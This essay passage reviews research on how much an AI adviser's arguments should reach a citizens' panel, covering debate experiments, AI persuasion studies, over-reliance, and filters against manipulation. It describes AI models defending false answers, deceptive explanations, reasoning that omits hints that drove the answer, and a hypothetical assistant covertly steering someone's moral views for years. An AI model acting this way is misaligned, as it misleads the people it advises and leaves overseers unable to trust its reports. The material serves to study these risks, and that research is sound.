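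*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) includes a simple case where the result depends on what the workers report. A manager has to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and each worker sees only part of it. If one worker has 3, 5 and 9 and another has 7, 8 and 12, the answer is 5. But if each worker reports only its smallest number, the manager receives 3 and 7 and answers 7. The instructions therefore tell each worker to report its two smallest numbers, which is always enough, though somebody had to understand the whole task to know that.

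Models also become less accurate as their input grows, so dividing a task can help them even when safety is not the aim. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model search a long text with a program and call copies of itself on short passages. This method handled texts more than ten times longer than the model could read at once, and did better than direct reading on shorter ones. The main model could still inspect any passage it chose, so the method was a way to manage long texts, not to restrict access to them.

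Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small model to split long documents among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On a test of collecting information from across a document, this system scored 0.56 on documents of 80,000 tokens, 0.46 at 160,000 and 0.47 at 320,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received the whole document, scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.48. The divided system was clearly behind only at 160,000 tokens, but each score is based on just 30 questions.

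In another test, the copies found a particular sentence every time, however long the document was. But when they had to find the most common words, their score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund attributes the drop to combining reports in a way that lost information. For example, if every copy reports only the three most common words in its section, a word that ranks fourth in every section is never reported, even though it might be the most common word overall.

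Without training, models divided work as badly as Ought's players had. They sometimes handed a copy the whole original question. One model built such large trees of copies that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still counted too many items. Sandlund therefore trained the small model on worked examples of good division. Neither people nor models seem to find good ways of splitting a task just by being told to split it.

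### Facts that matter only together

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested whether workers could repair these losses by talking to one another. It used "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists had long used on people. In these tasks, every member of a group knows some shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and each also knows something the others don't. The right answer becomes clear only when they put these private facts together.

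In one task, a group has to choose where to send people in an emergency. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge, which on its own suggests that the bridge is usable. Another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving a hill that had looked like the worst choice. As with the "rich kids" in the film review, the meaning of each fact depends on information its holder doesn't have.

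Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of models chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single models with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Most of the tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts but not with only some of them, so the selection created part of the gap. It did not determine how little discussion would help, though. The models could use a private fact once one of them mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others might know, and larger groups did worse.

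People had the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, 12.5 per cent chose correctly before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent of those who had all the facts from the start. Li and colleagues found that more structured communication helped the models substantially. A panel that divided an argument among its members would probably need something similar, such as a rule that everyone reads out their piece before anyone gives an opinion. But everyone would then have heard the whole argument, which would remove the protection that came from dividing it.

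### How much did the workers understand?

Most of these experiments recorded only whether the group's answer was correct, but a group can reach a correct answer that no member understands. The experiments also differed enormously in how much each worker could see. The sizes below use Shannon's estimate of one bit per character and a more recent estimate of 3.7 bits per token.

| Experiment | What one worker could see | Size in bits | Test of workers' understanding |
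|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The problem, notes and code, for ten minutes | No fixed limit | None |
| Claim trees, depth 2 (Ought) | Up to 600 characters of evidence for and against one claim | About 600 | None |
| Wheel, no theories (Derex and colleagues) | Two earlier arrangements and their speeds | About 29, plus the speeds | Ten predictions |
| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | The position and last move, plus fixed instructions | About 32, plus the last move | None |
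| Long documents (Sandlund) | 8,000 tokens | About 30,000 | None |

Only the wheel experiment measured understanding, which stayed flat while performance rose. Its test covers something like one of the abilities on Hills's list, judging new cases, but the students never had to explain a correct answer. Ought's judges did write explanations, each for a single step. A judge who accepted that four subclaims supported a conclusion could not tell whether the subclaims were true, so she could not have explained the group's verdict even if it was perfect.

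None of the experiments posed a moral question, and all of them had an independent standard for judging the results. Project Euler checks answers automatically, a timer measured the wheels, anyone can replay the moves of a puzzle, and Ought's experts had read the reviews. The researchers learned from these standards that some ways of dividing the work had failed. A panel that divided up the question of what it owes to future generations might lose a consideration, as Sandlund's copies lost common words, and no later result would reveal the loss.

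Researchers also did not test whether dividing an argument protects people from manipulation. Ought came closest, using a malicious expert and trees for false claims, but it did not compare judges who saw one step with judges who read the whole argument. To measure any protection, researchers would have to show the same manipulative argument whole to some people and in pieces to others, then count how many people each version misled. They would also have to test an honest argument both ways, because division does not protect people if it makes honest and manipulative arguments equally unconvincing.

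## Do reasons help people judge, or help the sender persuade them?

Reading the adviser's 400 words would improve the panel's judgment only if its members accept sound arguments more often than unsound ones. People who object to narrow channels usually assume it would, and researchers have measured whether people do favor sound arguments. In the usual experiment, a question has one right and one wrong answer, someone argues for one or both, and a judge who doesn't know the answer has to choose. The researchers must know the right answer, so most of these experiments ask about stories, medicine or science rather than ethics.

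### Judges who had not read the story

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 online workers a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which they had 90 seconds to look through. Sometimes the workers had only the story. Sometimes they also saw short passages that hired writers had chosen as evidence, and sometimes they saw both the passages and an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. The writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they had defended, even if it was wrong.

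The passages helped the workers, who did best when they had the passages without the arguments. When they had both, those who said they had ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who said they had read them. A quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

Neither argument in that experiment replied to the other, which might explain the result. The same group therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with only the story and passages, and 72.2 per cent of the time when they also read both rounds of arguments, a difference that was not significant. The arguments also didn't help when the researchers changed the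 payments so that judges were better off abstaining when unsure.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story they were asked about. In each debate, two people who had read it argued for opposite answers. Many of the debaters came from a university debating team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of cases in which they heard from a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to the right or the wrong answer at random. Advisers assigned to the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40 per cent of cases.

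A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a similar result with language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after hearing a single adviser, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

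These results conflict less than they seem to. Parrish's judges could look at the story and had the selected passages, so in the second experiment they could score about 75 per cent without the arguments. The later judges started close to guessing and could learn about the story only from the debaters, so even one well-chosen quotation could help a lot. They also had more practice. Michael's judges learned the right answer after every debate, and Khan kept 21 of 30 judges after a training and test phase.

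The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared passages plus arguments with passages alone, whereas Michael and Khan compared two advisers with one adviser or none. The later results with human judges therefore show that a debate is better than a single advocate, but not that the debaters' arguments added anything to their quotations. It remains unclear whether the panel needs the adviser's reasoning or only the documents the adviser would cite.

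Michael and colleagues also measured how much their judges learned about the answer. The average debate ran for 2.7 rounds and gave the judge 0.09 bits a round, about a quarter of a bit in all. The debaters' text contained about 3,600 bits by Shannon's estimate. A judge who was always 84 per cent confident, and right 84 per cent of the time, would have gained about 0.37 bits. The real judges gained less, partly because they were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Judges who heard a single adviser gained about 0.04 bits over four rounds, although these advisers quoted more of the story per round than debaters did.

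### Judges who already have an opinion

Most members of an energy panel would already have views about energy, whereas nobody starts with strong views about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people with firm beliefs about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after an exchange with AI systems that could cite reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, again assigned at random to the right or the wrong side, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

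Many judges with a single adviser changed their answers, which the average does not show. Of the judges who began with the wrong answer and heard the adviser argue for the right one, 75 per cent changed their minds. So did 51 per cent of those who began with the right answer and heard the adviser argue for the wrong one. Rearranging the published results shows how often judges agreed with the adviser at each stage.

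| Judges who agreed with the adviser's answer | Adviser right (218 sessions) | Adviser wrong (230 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the argument | 62% | 39% |
| After reading the argument | 84% | 63% |

The argument made judges more likely to agree with the adviser in both columns. But the ratio between the columns fell from about 1.6 to 1.3, so their agreement became weaker evidence.

These figures can replace the invented acceptance rates used earlier for the energy panel, which was 77 per cent confident after a bare "yes". If the panel had already formed a view that matched the adviser's, its confidence should rise to about 84 per cent. If it read the argument first and then agreed, its confidence should rise only to between 81 and 82 per cent. The difference is small and might not reappear in another experiment. But it is the opposite of what critics of narrow channels would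 expect, and it supports Nguyen's advice to think a question through before looking at someone else's answer.

The newest experiment with human judges gives weaker support for debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and, unlike those in the earlier studies, had no source text to quote from. Each judge saw only one exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate, and fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, among those with a single adviser.

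The rise is statistically significant, but the judges started almost nine points below 50 per cent, so random guessing would have accounted for that much of the gain. The percentages fit a final score of 53 right answers out of 92, which by itself is not clearly better than chance. Another group read the debates before discussing them with one another and rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, though that gain was not significant once the researchers had allowed for the number of tests they ran. Together, the results suggest that debate helped somewhat, but much less than it had when debaters could quote a text.

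Discussion afterwards did not help the second group, which scored 63.0 per cent before talking and 62.2 per cent after. Combining separate answers worked better. When the researchers sorted judges into groups and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. A citizens' panel might therefore do better to vote after reading both sides than to discuss them until it agrees, which is a problem if the government convened it to deliberate.

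Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a point the debaters had not argued about, but on the same subject, which comes close to one of Hills's tests of understanding. For example, someone who has learned from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners really flew should be able to work out that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight rather than a test flight. These judges scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question. That is encouraging, but the uncertainty range was 49 to 67 per cent, so the experiment cannot show that their understanding carried over.

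Weaker AI models did not reliably benefit from reading the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Reasons that help a person judge may not help a model, which matters for schemes such as iterated amplification, in which a trained model soon replaces most of the human overseers.

### What makes an AI's argument persuasive

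Debate experiments measure whether people end up with the right answer, while persuasion experiments measure only how far people move towards the answer the sender wants. AI systems do very well in persuasion experiments.

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people talked with language models about political issues. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), persuasion in these experiments came mainly from replies rich in factual information, rather than from larger models or messages tailored to the reader. The same review reports that AI systems swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The Science study also found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive tended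 to make them less accurate.

In the 2026 experiments mentioned earlier, AI systems persuaded people more than elite debaters did, and Hackenburg and colleagues looked into why. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and held it to about 55 words a message, it did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it.

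This in effect tested narrowing a channel by length. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation and moved people about 14 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat on a neutral topic did. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words and moved them about 10 points. Cutting the text by four-fifths removed only about 30 per cent of the effect, and some of that reduction may have been due to the slower pace. The energy adviser's argument is 400 words, close to the restricted AI's 350, so a limit that allowed an argument of that length would give the panel only modest protection.

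The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive each group was, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims, like true ones, made them feel that they had learned a lot.

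A filter that looks for flattery, threats or frightening anecdotes would leave in the claims, which seem to persuade people most. It could also check the claims for accuracy, but an adviser could still choose 37 true ones that all favoured the same side.

Persuading people with information does not necessarily make them worse off. If an AI's claims are accurate, its readers may end up better informed than after an ordinary political campaign, and some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. The persuasive effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers asked again five to ten months later, though that would be too late to help a panel that votes the same afternoon.

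*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing a narrow channel with a wide one. People judged whether news headlines were true after an AI had classified each one, sometimes with an explanation. When the AI misled them, a wrong label with an explanation increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did.

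### Does an explanation make people trust a wrong answer?

An adviser that is honest and usually right can still cause trouble, because people may stop noticing its mistakes. Researchers call this over-reliance.

Explanations do not reliably stop people from accepting an AI's incorrect recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. This can look like an improvement, because if the AI is much better at the task than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores. The researchers noted that most studies in which explanations had seemed to help used such systems.

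Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could do better than simply deferring to an AI model. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. Participants could question an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and the researchers suggested ways to cross-examine it. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its first answers were right exactly three times in four.

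Participants got 71 per cent of the answers right, but would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's first answer every time. They gave the right answer on more than a third of the questions the model had got wrong (72 of 192), but the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. Raz warned about this loss, which comes from overruling a better judge.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. This made them defer less. Questioning the model multiplied their odds in favour of its answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for the other participants. Those who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. Overall they scored 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. Their stated confidence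 also matched their accuracy slightly less well.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's long answers by searching the internet. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who looks for pages that support an answer will usually find some, so a search can seem to confirm a false answer that would fail a proper test.

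Recchia and colleagues describe similar results from a wider review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which covered 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better than they were, while adding the AI usually helped when the people were better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no average loss, so the pattern may be changing as the systems improve or as people get used to them.

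### Reasons that did not produce the answer

All these experiments treat an argument as something to accept or reject on its merits. But a reader may also take it as a report of how the AI reached its answer, and that report may be wrong. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes what led to the answer.

An AI can write reasons that played no part in how it reached its answer. In their experiment, Carro and colleagues told copies of the same model to argue for the true and the false statement on each point. A judge who read only one side could not have worked out from it what the model would have said if simply asked.

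The same thing can happen when nobody assigns the model a side. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models a few worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong. They gave plausible reasons for choosing A and did not mention the pattern. The largest effect came when the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

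Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of fuller disclosure. Later systems have replaced both models and may have different rates.

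An unfaithful argument can still be a good one. If the adviser tells the panel that later generations will be richer, and that does justify the policy, it doesn't matter if the adviser reached its "yes" some other way. Mathematicians likewise judge a proof without asking how its author thought of it.

The panel also loses what the reasons would have told it about the adviser. A member who rejects the assumption about wealth may think she has found the weak point in the adviser's judgment, when the adviser would have answered "yes" anyway and given another reason. Asking the adviser what would change its answer has the same problem, because the reply may be no more faithful than the first explanation. The panel would learn more by asking the original question again in a new session, adding a description of a future in which people are poorer, and seeing whether the answer changes. This test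 takes one bit and doesn't depend on the adviser's account of itself.

### When are the reasons worth showing?

Whether reasons help people judge depends largely on what they already know. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people could judge a model's answers critically. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspected that successful participants had answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which will be true less and less often. Some general skills may stay useful for longer. In the experiment by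 Danry and colleagues, people found logically invalid explanations less convincing, so they could use their grasp of logic even where they lacked the facts.

The panel's members, or people they could invite, know something about the residents near the waste site that the adviser may not. They can correct an argument that relies on how those residents live, but a bare "yes" gives them nothing to correct.

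An opponent helps mainly by exposing what a single adviser leaves out. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 52 per cent of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser involved failing to get crucial evidence that the adviser was hiding. Debaters could not hide evidence so easily, because their opponents had read the same story. But in 46 per cent of the mistakes in debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had failed to use the evidence well, so the protection depends on the opponent's skill. Carro and colleagues report that another study from 2026 found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right.

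Khan and colleagues limit their claims to settings in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and a judge who could not see the text could not detect this. The results are roughly consistent with that limit. Debate raised accuracy to 84 and 88 per cent when software confirmed the quotations, and to 58 per cent in Carro's experiment, where there was nothing to quote, although the questions and judges also differed. The panel can ask for quotations from the engineering reports behind the estimated cost of the clean-up. But if a debater claims that a harm matters less because it comes later, a quotation could show only that some philosopher had once agreed. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions, and none of these experiments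 tested it on a question without an agreed answer.

The sender's aim matters most when there is only one sender. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that seemed most persuasive. With AI judges, this made debates more accurate but made a single adviser more misleading, because the adviser's arguments for wrong answers improved more than its arguments for right ones. Training an adviser to win people's approval may select for persuasiveness in a similar way, even if no one intends it to deceive.

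Earlier AI systems argued for false answers too clumsily for this to matter much. In 2023, when GPT-4 had to defend the wrong answer about a story, judges saw through it 87 per cent of the time, far more often than they saw through human advisers. The newer model in Carro's experiment was better at this, and judges who heard its case for one side finished no more accurate than they started.

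## Does a narrow channel move trust to whoever designs it?

The energy panel can protect itself from a persuasive adviser by reading less, but then a channel designer has to choose what gets through, in what form and to whom. Here, the designers are the organisers who convened the citizens' panel. Members who fear that the adviser might mislead them now have to trust the organisers not to mislead them either.

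A cap on bits limits only the adviser, not the people who design the channel. Suppose the organisers print a list of 32 permitted sentences of ten words each. The adviser picks one, which takes five bits. But the organisers wrote all 320 words, or about 1,400 bits by Shannon's estimate, and the members can read the whole list. That is about three-quarters as much information as the 1,800-bit argument the organisers wanted to keep out.

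### Five decisions that could change the vote

In the examples that follow, the adviser is honest and competent, and every message that reaches the panel is true.

The organisers decide which questions the panel may ask. Suppose the adviser thinks the policy is permissible, but that a slightly more expensive one, under which people pay for the clean-up now, would be much better. If the panel may ask only about the first policy, the adviser will answer "yes", and the panel will adopt it without learning about the better one.

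The organisers also decide which answers are possible. A one-word answer has no room for conditions, so if the adviser's answer is "yes, but only with a clean-up fund", the organisers' rounding instructions determine whether it becomes "yes" or "no". A longer list can be lopsided too. If 31 of 32 permitted sentences approve of the policy with various reservations, and the other is "No, not under any circumstances", an adviser with serious doubts will honestly choose one of the 31.

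A filter needs a rule about what counts as manipulation, and a rule that treats both sides alike can still favour one of them. Suppose the adviser lists ten reasons for the policy and ten against, and the filter removes any that describe suffering. Six of the reasons against the policy describe the suffering of families near the waste site, while one of the reasons for it describes suffering. The panel then reads nine reasons for the policy and four against.

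The organisers may let some members see more than others. They might let the three engineers on the panel read the full argument, since engineers can check the figures. The other 17 will probably ask the engineers what they thought, and if engineers tend to like the policy more than other people do, the panel will lean towards it. The organisers could equally well have given the full argument to the three members who live closest to the site.

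Whoever decides when to widen the channel can also influence the result. Suppose opinion is so evenly balanced that each vote is like a coin toss. The organisers treat a "yes" from the panel as final, but after a "no" they release another page of the adviser's argument and hold a new vote. Even if the extra pages persuade nobody, the chance of ending with a "yes" rises from 50 per cent to 75 per cent with a second vote and to about 88 per cent with a third.

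None of this requires bad intent. An organiser who believes that descriptions of suffering cloud people's judgment would write the same rule as one who wanted the policy to pass. The panel would have to examine the rules to discover the bias, because the messages are true and checking them, however carefully, would not reveal it.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

Nobody can build a filter to remove influence that people would reject on reflection until they have specified what "on reflection" means.

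*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines both terms by reference to "semi-ideal conditions", in which a person has been shown all the publicly available information that bears on her choice and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would hold. For example, suppose a member thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the waste site will leak, and would put it at 60 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 30 per cent is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 90 per cent, because either leaves her 30 points from 60 instead of 20.

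This definition covers true statements that mislead. It doesn't require anyone to establish what an AI system intends, and it doesn't assume that the person reasons well. Tarsney rejects judging a statement's effects by what is true or good, because an AI system could then hide evidence about vaccine side effects to preserve the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. He thinks this would in effect let developers or regulators promote their own beliefs and values.

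In principle, the organisers could apply Tarsney's test by giving a sample of citizens a few months in a good library. But he estimates that evaluating even one AI model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so he expects other AI systems to do most of it. A filter built on his definition would therefore rely on an AI's prediction of what people would think, and the designer would have trained that AI.

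The definition is also hard to apply when informed people disagree. Suppose that after months of study, 12 of the 20 members would endorse the policy and eight would reject it. A good argument against the policy moves the eight towards the choice they would endorse and the 12 away from theirs, so by the definition it manipulates the 12 but not the eight. The organisers could send each member a different text, but that would make it hard for the members to discuss the question. Or they could go by the majority and remove the argument. The panel would then read only the case for the side that the filter predicts will win, and its vote would seem to confirm the prediction.

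Tarsney contrasts his definition of manipulation with one by Carroll and colleagues, who say that a system manipulates people if it acts as if it had an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. An advertisement that openly comes from a power company is not covert, so it would pass this test, but it would fail Tarsney's if it won votes that people would regret after study. Kenton and colleagues look at the process instead, and count a message as manipulative if it benefits the system that sends it and works by, for instance, bypassing the person's rational deliberation. A moving story that serves the adviser's interests might fail that test, but it would pass Tarsney's if it led a member to the choice she would make under semi-ideal conditions. Each definition allows some messages that another would block, so whoever chooses the definition partly chooses what the panel will read.

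Tarsney would reduce the designer's power by having "defensive systems" add notes to misleading text, an approach he calls "minimal paternalism". The reader still sees the full original and can disagree with the note. He would also require AI-written content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output. Governments could make the notes compulsory, but he thinks this would be desirable only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, such as training the system on feedback from a random sample of the population. Companies could also adopt the notes as an industry standard, or charities could offer them through a browser plug-in.

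Notes let members judge the designer much better, but they don't protect anyone from exposure. Tarsney relies on people responding reasonably once they have seen both sides, and the debate experiments support that assumption only with qualifications.

### What if everyone had a filter?

The same problem would be much larger if every citizen used a personal AI system to screen what reached them. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about this in 2021, after Christiano published a fictional account of AI systems escaping human control. Christiano assumed that by the time AI persuasion became dangerous, most people would never encounter hostile content. Dai asked how they could avoid it without retreating into an "info bubble" with trusted people and AI systems and blocking everything else.

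Christiano expected people to ignore most messages from strangers, as they already do, and thought attackers usually couldn't force anyone to see information. Automated systems would read a message first and tell the recipient what effect it was meant to have. His main argument was that if an attacker can predict that a message will make someone act for reasons they wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defender can predict it too. The defender could then block the message or explain the false inference it invites. He acknowledged that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to guard against all of them, but he thought defenders had advantages of their own.

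One such advantage is that people could demand a deposit from anyone who wanted their attention, or make senders legally liable for harm. This could deter attackers even if defenders rarely caught them, or caught them only afterwards. With a deposit of £1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, each hostile message costs £50 on average, which would make most scams unprofitable. It would not deter a power company that stood to gain millions from the panel's vote. A deposit that size would also stop some of the families near the waste site from sending messages, so whoever sets the amount makes another decision that can tilt the result.

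Christiano expected the people who are easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future during this period. Many might regain it later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. He thought civilisation might fail to cope with the problem, even though it did not seem especially hard in principle.

Dai then described an attack that he thought would get through. Someone tells an AI assistant to talk with Paul, perhaps for years, to get him to believe a particular moral theory and spread it, and to keep the conversation natural enough to avoid suspicion. How could a filter distinguish this from an ordinary discussion about ethics?

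The only method Dai could think of was for Paul's system to model what an uncorrupted Dai would say and treat departures from the model as signs that someone had corrupted him. But people who think for themselves also change their minds in unexpected ways. If Dai did, his own AI system might warn him that telling Paul would raise his risk of being blocked, which would give him a reason to keep his new idea to himself. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on people's own thinking. If the filters had a poor model of how people change their minds, people might be unable to correct it together, because each person's filter could treat a proposed correction as part of an attack.

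Christiano replied that he would look at the effects of a message rather than try to judge whether the speaker had been corrupted. In his simple example, X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ is the judgment she actually reaches, and X″ is her AI system's best estimate of X after it has seen X′. The system acts on X″. An attacker sends her a message to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well.

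If the system knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push X″ in a direction he can predict. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that the system starts out 50 per cent confident that a member would approve of the policy after ideal deliberation. Without interference, her actual judgment matches her ideal one 80 per cent of the time. The attacker's message changes half of her would-be "no" answers to "yes".

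| | The system knows what the message does | The system doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| X″ after she says "yes" (75% of the time) | 60% | 80% |
| X″ after she says "no" (25% of the time) | 20% | 20% |
| Average X″ | 50% | 65% |

If the system has information about the message, it discounts her "yes" and its average estimate stays at 50 per cent, so the attacker gains nothing on average. If it lacks that information, he gains 15 points. But as Christiano himself pointed out, the attacker does some damage even in the first case, because her "yes" becomes weaker evidence of what she really values.

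But the defence protects the system's estimate rather than the member. She has said "yes" and means it, yet the system treats her answer as weak evidence about a judgment she has never made. If she complains that it isn't listening to her, it could discount the complaint in the same way. The system acts on what she would have thought if its estimate is right, but if the estimate is wrong, it overrules her and she has no obvious way to correct it.

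Christiano listed three complications. Nobody has defined the ideal process that produces X. An AI system that defers to people properly would do something quite different from treating their judgments as evidence. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

Christiano thought the last of these was probably what worried Dai. In his example, an attacker repeatedly thinks of five remarks that a person might naturally make and sends the one that most favours his conclusion. An honest speaker would make the most favourable of the five remarks by chance one time in five, and would do so ten times in a row in only about one in ten million conversations. Christiano expected a capable defender to notice after a few remarks that the errors all favoured the same conclusion.

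But the defender sees only the remark that arrives, not the other four. It can tell that the remark favours the conclusion, but it may not know whether someone selected it for that reason or whether the truth favours the conclusion too. Christiano said that this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and you and your AI system don't, or when you want to defer to a process that includes other people.

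That is a large exception for the energy panel. Its members need to hear from the families near the waste site, who know what living there is like. The members also have reasons to want a conclusion that citizens reached together. For such questions, Christiano proposed telling one's AI system not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen data for new moral ideas, which means that someone has to choose the data. He also hoped that people could postpone most moral deliberation until the dangerous period had passed, but worried that they would keep arguing on the internet and tell their systems not to protect them.

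Christiano's argument seems strong for scams, threats and factual falsehoods, where a capable defender can explain what is wrong with a message. Dai's objection still applies to contested moral questions, because the defender would need to know how people ought to change their minds.

### How courts limit a judge's power over the evidence

In common-law courts, a judge already decides what evidence the jury may hear. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the US Congress enacted in 1975, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. *Social Science Findings and the Jury's Ability to Disregard Evidence* lists other grounds for exclusion, including rules against most hearsay and against privileged material. Jurors also might not hear about a defendant's past crimes.

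In 1991 Alvin Goldman used these rules to question an attractive principle. It says that if you control the evidence someone will use to answer a question, you should give them everything relevant that you can easily provide. Courts break this principle, and Goldman thought this could make jurors more likely to reach the truth. He called the practice "epistemic paternalism". The judge interferes with what jurors learn, without consulting them, to make the verdict more accurate. An organiser who gives the panel a bare "yes" could offer the same defence.

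Goldman's defence requires a reason to think that people judge better with less evidence. In *Evidence Law and the Jury* (2008), Dufraimont calls the strategy of withholding evidence counterintuitive, since truth seems most likely to emerge when people reason freely from all the available information. She sets out to reassess the orthodox explanation for it, which rests on the belief that untrained jurors lack the competence to evaluate evidence.

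A judge may have reason to exclude evidence even if jurors aren't gullible. In *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008) built a mathematical model in which processing evidence takes jurors effort, and a judge excludes some of it so that they concentrate on something more informative. Suppose some gossip about the defendant would let jurors reach the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, while a thick file of accounts would let them do so 95 per cent of the time. They will read the file only if it improves their chances by at least 30 percentage points. If they hear the gossip, the file would add only 25 points, so they skip it. If the judge excludes the gossip, they start from 50 per cent and the file adds 45 points, so they read it and reach the right verdict 95 per cent of the time instead of 70.

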